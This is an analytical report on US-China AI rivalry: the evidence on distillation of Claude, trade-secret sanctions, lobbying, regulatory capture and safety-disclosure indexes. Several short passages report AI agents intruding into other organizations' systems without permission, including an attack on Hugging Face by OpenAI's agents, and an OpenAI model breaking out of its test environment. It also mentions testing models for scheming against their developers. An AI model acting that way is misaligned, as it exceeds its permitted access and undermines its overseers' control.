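The table converts the published exchange totals into tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, at an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange. It compares them with an assumed full training run of 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek reported for V3. Lawfare reported the first set of Alibaba figures from a letter Anthropic sent to American lawmakers. The second set is from Anthropic's September report, as given by Financial Express.

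| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Tokens | Share of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | Not given | – | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| All three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 | 58 billion | 0.4% |
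| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | About 43,000 | 302 billion | 2% |

An average of 670 exchanges per account is not suspicious in itself, since a programmer whose coding agent calls Claude repeatedly could reach that in a few days. Anthropic relies on patterns such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. These are better evidence of coordination, but coordinated accounts can belong to a reseller rather than a lab. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on "transfer stations", Chinese services that openly resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Many of the people behind fraudulent accounts may have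 only wanted cheap help with their code.

The advisory suggests that American companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspected a customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The two sets of Alibaba figures are hard to reconcile. The periods they cover overlap by about five weeks, yet the later set has five times as many exchanges from about a seventh as many accounts. Anthropic may have counted different groups of operators, or the figure of 3,500 accounts may include only those active at the peak, when traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

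All these campaigns involved far fewer tokens than a full training run. Their estimated shares depend on the assumed length of each exchange. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, which long coding tasks could easily reach, every share would be five times larger, and Alibaba's would be about 10%. The advisory's description, which SecureWorld paraphrases as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", suggests an average in the thousands or less.

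But these shares understate what distillation can do. Models learn general knowledge from ordinary text for most of a training run. Developers use distilled answers mainly at the end, to teach particular skills, which takes far less data. Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers further trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 14 times the size of that training set. The numbers are therefore consistent with real help in reasoning or coding, but they can't establish the advisory's claim that American outputs were the "core" of these companies' work.

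### Did the outputs go into the models?

Some of the advisory's claims conflict with model release dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out. The three could therefore have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1, not to the original R1, which shook stock markets. Older OpenAI models could have contributed to the original releases. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation when R1 appeared. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because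 it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they offered no estimate of their own.

Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, raised a similar objection about Kimi K3. He told TechCrunch that Fable 5 had been publicly available only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to collect the data, train a model and release it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and more of their training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scored.

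Hancock's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mostly from Fable. It doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, and Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot had used Fable "for the development of" the model. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That fits the accusation, but it comes from the alleged victim. The public record doesn't show how much, if at all, training on Fable's answers improved Kimi K3.

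The best independent evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project was one of many that used US models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

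These papers show beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. They are also hard to reconcile with Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning's statement, quoted by the Associated Press, that China's AI comes from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". But researchers who publish their methods are not running a covert campaign, and the papers don't show that Alibaba built its best models this way. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

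### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The phrase in the advisory claims only that the government was likely aware, which does not mean that it directed, funded or approved the activity. "Likely" also leaves room for doubt. In the American intelligence agencies' standards for analytic writing, it means a probability of 55 to 80%, though the advisory may not use the word in that sense. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction or coordination, and offers the government's awareness as an inference.

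How much the phrase tells us depends on what the government was aware of. By September 2026 Beijing certainly knew about the accusations, because Anthropic had made them publicly in February and American officials had raised them with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. It also knew about the resale market, since the Ministry of State Security warned Chinese users on 8 June that transfer stations might leak their data, according to a translation by Sinocism. But officials could know all this without knowing that the accusations were true or what Moonshot does with Claude. The claim would be more serious if it meant that officials knew about particular campaigns while they were under way, some of them as early as 2024. The published accounts of the advisory give no evidence of that.

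The Chinese government seems to want the benefits of distillation and to have asked few questions about where the data comes from. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that save computing power. None of the documents that Reuters reviewed tells companies to distill American models. In the months before November, developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. The companies would have had less reason to ask if the state had ordered the campaigns.

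### The October trade-secret case

The dispute turned to a different kind of copying on 19 October, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai. A jury had convicted him in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI systems. He allegedly copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

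Unlike the evidence in the distillation dispute, the evidence against Ding was tested in court. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets, and lost. Ding was also charged with economic espionage, which under American law requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. So far, the conviction supports the claim that one engineer stole from Google, but not that he did it for Beijing.

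The sanctions went further than the verdict. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department used a law that lets it punish foreign organizations involved in significant theft of trade secrets. Four of the five are connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested and says nobody contacted it before the sanctions. Bank or share records could quickly settle whether it invested.

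China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets". It also objected to a new order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, which it called overstretching national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry's general statement doesn't address the evidence against Ding, though one theft can't disprove its claim about China's progress as a whole.

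### Is there a double standard?

The ministry bases its charge of a double standard on its claim that American companies also distill Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the claim but names none of the companies.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't by itself show a double standard, because the developers' terms differ. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that explicitly allows distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. An American startup that distills R1 therefore has DeepSeek's permission, while a Chinese lab that distills Claude through false accounts is breaking a contract and hiding its identity.

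A stronger version of the ministry's argument is that American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and media companies are suing them over it, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had taken from pirate libraries. This makes it awkward for Anthropic to call unauthorized training on its outputs "IP theft", as its policy chief Sarah Heck did in July. Authors may have a stronger legal claim than Anthropic does, since American copyright law protects human authorship and Claude's answers may not qualify. The comparison doesn't weaken the accusation of fraud, which concerns how the labs got access rather than who owns the text.

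The terms of use also contain two separate rules. The first forbids using Claude to train a competitor, and the second excludes Chinese companies altogether, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese lab that used Claude only to fix its payroll software would break the second rule but not the first. When an American agency refers to "unauthorized access", it may mean a violation of either rule.

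China protects its own technology in similar ways. In October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including core large models, to its list of restricted exports. The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) describes draft rules, published a week after the American sanctions, that would let the ministry penalize foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets and endanger national security. The accused would have limited procedural protections. Given these proposals, it would be hard for the ministry to object in principle to treating trade secrets as a security matter.

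The disagreement may be narrower in private. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials at the Chengdu meetings defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

### What copying has to do with safety

Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models lack safeguards. Its February post cites no test of this. The post first makes the claim without qualification, then two sentences later says only that such models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards.

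A distilled model could plausibly lack the original's safeguards. A lab that wants coding skills will collect answers about code and has little reason to collect thousands of examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon, so its model will learn to code without learning to refuse. The safeguards were never copied, rather than stripped out, and the lab can still train the model to refuse afterwards. Z.ai is one of the companies accused of large-scale distillation, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests when CAISI tested it. A distilled model's safety therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after distillation.

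Kratsios made a different argument in his April memo, warning, according to Axios, that copying can remove guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those are political qualities, and a model could lose them while still refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which is relevant to Kratsios's argument. If this is true, DeepSeek was using an American model to help its own model comply with Chinese political rules.

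The stronger safety argument is about capability. If distillation helps a Chinese lab's models gain hacking skills several months sooner, and the lab then publishes the weights, criminals get those skills earlier and defenders have less time to prepare. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner. The argument doesn't depend on whether safeguards survive copying, but it does depend on how much time distillation saves, the quantity for which there is the least published evidence. The danger would be the same if the lab had reached that ability through its own research, or if an American company had published the weights.

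China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", and in many cases it is. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as one about where industry practice begins. Anthropic may lose customers because Alibaba copied Claude's skill at customer service, one of the uses the advisory lists, but nobody becomes less safe. Copying a model's ability to find software flaws, however, could make people less safe. The accusers rarely separate the two kinds of copying, and we can't tell from a total of 16 million exchanges how many were of either kind.

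Researchers could test the claim that distilled models lose safeguards. They would train two copies of the same open-weight model, one on a strong model's coding answers and the other on equally good answers written by people, and then give both the same harmful requests. If both became less likely to refuse, the cause would be the narrow training rather than the copying. If only the distilled copy did, that result would be the evidence missing from Anthropic's February post.

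## Who gains from these claims?

Almost every party to this dispute gains if people believe its claims. Anthropic would win customers if buyers distrusted cheap Chinese models, and Moonshot would win them if buyers dismissed Anthropic's warnings as salesmanship. Governments, chipmakers and campaigners have interests too.

| Who | Main claim | Gain if people believe it | Cost of making it |
|---|---|---|---|
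| Closed-model American labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | China must not lead in AI, and Chinese models are copied or unsafe | Fewer cheap competitors, more government customers, a higher valuation | Lost Chinese business, and new duties if lawmakers act on the warnings |
| American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia and Meta | Closed labs exaggerate the danger to keep open models out | Freedom to publish without new duties | Some blame if criminals misuse their models |
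| Chip sellers, chiefly Nvidia | Selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology | Access to a very large market | Hostile questions from Congress |
| American security agencies | Chinese companies systematically copy American AI | Larger budgets and powers | Lost trust if they are wrong, exposed sources if they publish their evidence |
| Safety groups | Powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it | The rules they want, donations, influence | Poor relations with an administration that dislikes regulation |
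| Chinese open-weight labs | American warnings protect expensive closed models | Users and investors | Almost none in China |
| The Chinese state | American warnings are an excuse for containment | Foreign markets, looser chip controls, a bigger say in standards | Almost none at home, some awkwardness if it later restricts Chinese models itself |

Safety groups may be less disinterested than they look, because some of their money comes from the labs. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI rules, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

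### How much money is involved

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that China's AI market could be worth $50 billion to the company, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). Nvidia has since grown quickly without it. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and Nvidia assumed no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. At that rate, another $50 billion would add about 12% to a year's data-center sales, which gives Nvidia ample reason to lobby even though it can prosper without China.

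Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, told CBS that Nvidia had vetoed even the sentence "we recognize your national security concerns". Nvidia replied that its general counsel, who helped direct the lobbying, "engages in respectful back-and-forth".

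Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and another $2.11 million from July to September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia spent $6.04 million over the same nine months, though it uses a different accounting method. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls, and Nvidia for looser ones.

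Chinese labs also have investors to impress. In October 2026 Moonshot closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to Bloomberg reports cited by NDTV Profit. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. That figure excludes startups that use only closed models, so if a quarter of all startups used open models, about a fifth of all startups would depend on Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for possible stock market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, according to an Associated Press report cited by the Global Times.

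### Regulatory capture

After Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report, Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is, partly because this raises barriers to entry.

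A sincere warning can still lead to rules that favor the company that gave it. Testing and outside evaluation often cost a small company about as much as a large one. A rule that costs $10 million a year to follow takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% from one with $100 million. A developer that publishes its models' weights can't comply with a rule that requires it to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. A ban on Chinese models removes cheap competitors.

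If the leading companies agreed to slow down, each could also delay a model without losing customers to the others. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies may need this protection to warn each other about dangerous models, but companies that only wanted to compete less would ask for it too.

The usual reply is that the companies proposing these duties would also have to obey them. Anthropic already has some experience of government restrictions. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS, and the model was not released to the public until July.

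But this reply is more convincing for some proposals than for others, because a rule that binds every company can still hurt them unequally. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would most affect companies that use their own frontier models to build the next ones, including Anthropic, and would hardly affect a small lab with no frontier model. Chip controls and measures against distillation do Anthropic little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors, so the capture charge is much stronger against those proposals.

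In May 2025 Anthropic angered White House staff by lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). A company that only wanted Washington's help against its competitors had little reason to oppose the bill. But different rules in every state would be hardest on small companies, so the lobbying doesn't settle what Anthropic's motive was.

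Anthropic's accusers are no more neutral than it is. LeCun worked for Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, and Sacks advised an administration that opposes AI regulation. Their argument that rules can favor large companies is still sound, but it applies to particular rules rather than to everything Anthropic says about danger.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to reward them.

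The coalition for chip controls includes both of Yandle's groups. The Baptists are people who fear what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, and the bootleggers are American labs that compete with DeepSeek. The coalition against regulation also includes both. Some members sincerely believe that open models keep power from concentrating, as DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu does, while others are investors and chip sellers who would earn more without regulation. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but Anthropic may well belong to both groups.

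The two groups usually disagree about the details of a rule. A Baptist wants people to drink less on Sunday, but a bootlegger only needs the shops to be shut. Someone worried about dangerous AI should want a rule to cover every model with dangerous abilities, but a company worried about competition could be satisfied with a ban on Chinese ones. Chatham House points out that the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment ran on American chips, in an American data center, for an American company. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. Chatham House concludes that such measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic but do little to govern what AI can do.

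### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Sincere and insincere companies can both publish essays about the danger from China, so an essay is weak evidence of sincerity. A costly signal is an act that would be harder or more expensive if the claim behind it were false. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

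Spending money on safety shows that a company is sincere only if the same act would cost an insincere company more. Suppose a company gains $100 million if people believe it takes safety seriously. If an act costs a sincere company $50 million and an insincere one $200 million, only the sincere company gains by doing it, so outsiders can tell the two apart. If it costs each company $50 million, both will do it, and outsiders learn nothing from the spending. Opening safety records to outside inspectors is closer to the first case, because inspection would do more harm to a company that has been cutting corners than to one with nothing to hide.

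Any offsetting gain must be subtracted from the cost. A signal that is still costly after that shows only what the company believes, and the company may be wrong.

### Three costly acts

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies anywhere in the world that were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". According to TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later said that limiting the use of its models in China had cost the company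 a significant share of its revenue at the time.

Anthropic's real loss may have been smaller. KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reports that users in China kept reaching Claude through relay sites. Some of the money they paid presumably went to Anthropic. But Z.ai and Moonshot pursued the customers it had turned away, and Anthropic accepted that it would lose business to rivals, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025).

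Anthropic could easily afford a loss of $300 million. RTÉ reported that in the same week as the ban, the company announced it had raised $13 billion, more than 40 times that amount. It announced the funding before the ban, so the ban probably did not bring in the money. A more likely gain is that the ban made Claude harder to copy, so even a company that cared only about copying would have had a reason to impose it. Anthropic may also have wanted to please Washington, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because it was lobbying against the White House on state AI laws that same year. The ban is fairly good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about keeping Claude away from the Chinese state, though not evidence of what that state would do with Claude.

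It is harder to tell whether the companies gained from the training pauses of 2026. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and Anthropic put off training its next model in November, and both probably lost ground to competitors. But OpenAI slowed down after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a problem any company would have needed to fix, whatever it believed about AI in general. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also sent both companies formal demands for information about safety incidents. Caution may therefore save them legal trouble.

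A pause would set the company back even less if it had already planned to spend those weeks on testing, or was waiting for chips. Outside evaluators could check this from training schedules and computing records. A company that fears a Chinese lead would also see more harm in pausing. Anthropic's delay therefore suggests that it takes the danger from its own models seriously, or that it thinks the American lead is safe for now. The delay doesn't support the claim that China is the greater danger.

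Chinese labs give up potential revenue when they publish weights, because anyone can then run the model without paying them. They do it often. NDTV Profit cites a Nikkei Asia report that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month around the time of Amodei's call to slow down. The labs also gain users and valuations like Moonshot's. Publishing weights looks like a good business strategy for a challenger, so it is weak evidence of generosity.

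Publishing a model's weights is better evidence about access than about safety, because a lab can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, though it can stop publishing new ones. If it is evidence about safety at all, it suggests that the lab is less concerned, since publishing is a smaller sacrifice for a lab that doesn't worry much about misuse.

### Paid campaigns about China

Leading the Future accounts for the largest documented political spending with a China theme. It is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. At its launch in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). In practice, it wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. It received $125 million from OpenAI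 president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to federal election filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

One of its affiliates ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, that never explicitly mentioned AI. It said only that he supported investment in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Many of the advertisements on both sides mention neither AI nor its regulation. Election filings don't break spending down by message, so they don't show how much of the $125 million went to warnings about China.

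Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and free up other donors' money for elections.

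By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in all. Most of the Republicans that either side backed in close races lost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

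Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by the investigator Philip Dowdell, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Some of the articles praised Nvidia's chip sales to China, while others attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Only three took a cautious or pro-safety line.

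Dowdell inferred the payments mainly from the links in the posts, which passed through a tracking address connected to Urban Legend, a firm that pays influencers for clicks. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organized the posts, but they don't identify the client. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. The posts about chip sales may have had a different sponsor, and the links don't show that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

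### The Chinese state's message

Beijing promotes the opposite message through media it controls. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, June 2026) opened with an American report about influencers paid to warn about China, as an example of how Washington "hypes" the threat. It then described the influencers, congressional hearings, an intelligence assessment it called "hysterical", and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as parts of one effort. It objected that CAISI's evaluation served American industrial policy, but that motive would not make the test results wrong.

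People's Daily Online also said that critics accuse Americans of exaggerating the threat to win both lighter regulation and export controls. In the United States, these goals mostly belong to opposing camps. Leading the Future wants lighter regulation, Nvidia wants looser export controls, and Anthropic wants tighter controls and more regulation. Still, the paid influencers embarrass the American side, and People's Daily Online was right to call attention to them. Its own sponsorship is also easier to see, since readers can find out that the Communist Party runs the newspaper, while most of the posts Dowdell found did not disclose that they were paid for.

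Xi Jinping made a more attractive version of the case in Shanghai on 17 July, when he called for "a symphony of international cooperation" in AI and promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House judged China's approach "similarly competitive" to Washington's, because both governments focus on who may have AI models rather than what the models do.

### What a motive can't settle

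If a company would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim should barely change how likely we think it is to be true. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason in 2025 to say that DeepSeek's R1 had weak safeguards, and CAISI's tests later supported the claim. Chinese state media had an equally obvious reason to publicize the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed that the attack happened.

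## What do developers in each country disclose about their own models and incidents?

The leading American developers publish far more about their models' risks than Chinese developers do, but they have been less open about accidents. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems without permission, and some of these intrusions did not become public for about three months. Chinese labs rarely publish safety results, although several have described their agents' bad behavior in technical papers. None has announced a similar intrusion.

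### Test results

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The reports vary in quality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, praises Anthropic for testing whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. It credits OpenAI with running a broader set of tests and making more use of outside testers, but describes "gaping holes" in the testing at Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI.

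The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested its model. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this doesn't show how any particular model performed.

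The 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem because it treats minor releases the same as major ones. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that 116 of the 857 were research models, and that a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A company that published results for its best model but not for nine smaller versions would score 10%. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so there is no comparable American figure. It also cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing them. Its more important finding, which the number of minor models does not affect, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

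Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is one of the better Chinese examples of risk disclosure. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the model's hacking skills create "clear dual-use risks", meaning both attackers and defenders could use them. Z.ai let selected security partners try the model first and planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while it finished its safety evaluations. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

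The card discloses a dangerous ability, but it presents the hacking scores as achievements, next to the coding scores. The scores don't show how often the model refuses to help criminals. CAISI noted a similar omission in its assessment of GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no results on agent security.

### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will look for, what level of each is too high, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not done so by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index.

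The American frameworks are weaker than they may sound. Some lack measurable thresholds or independent audits. The institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers, and says it remains unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold, and the institute asks Anthropic to reverse this change. The public can compare Anthropic's new promise with its old one, but outsiders would have no way of noticing if DeepSeek relaxed an internal rule it had never published.

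### What the independent scores measure

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute, and the overall grade is the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The Stanford scores in the table come from a list published by the news site AIgazine.

| Company | Overall grade | Testing for dangerous abilities | Safety framework | Current harms | Stanford score, out of 100 |
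|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Stanford: Google) | C | C+ | C | C | 41 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | 31 |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | – |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- | – |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D- | C- | 26 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | 32 |

Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta and xAI for current harms, which depend partly on how models do in standard safety tests. Of the areas in the table, Z.ai and Alibaba fail only in testing, where a company gets credit mainly for work that outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F for testing is therefore good evidence that it publishes little, but much weaker evidence that it tests little.

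The institute's own priorities affect the scores. It campaigns against the dangers of very powerful AI, and a sixth of the overall grade is for existential safety, or preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. It can also get credit for taking part in a G7 reporting process, although China isn't a member of the G7. To reduce bias, the institute gave its graders an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven graders was Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Going by the letter grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still be the top four, in the same order, without existential safety and information sharing.

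The two indexes differ most on DeepSeek, which fails the institute's but comes within three points of OpenAI in Stanford's. One reason is that Stanford gives companies credit for explaining how they built their models, which DeepSeek does fairly well in its technical papers, while the institute gives more weight to how they manage risk. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a high score, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. The average score was only 40 (Stanford University, 2025).

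Stanford's scores are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all from the first half of 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, but Stanford's team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that writes its own report can point to information that an outsider might miss, so this difference may have slightly raised OpenAI's score relative to DeepSeek's.

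Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, runs its own tests rather than grading documents. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold. Such tests can fill part of the gap in Chinese developers' disclosures. But Concordia works with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which may make it reluctant to embarrass Chinese partners.

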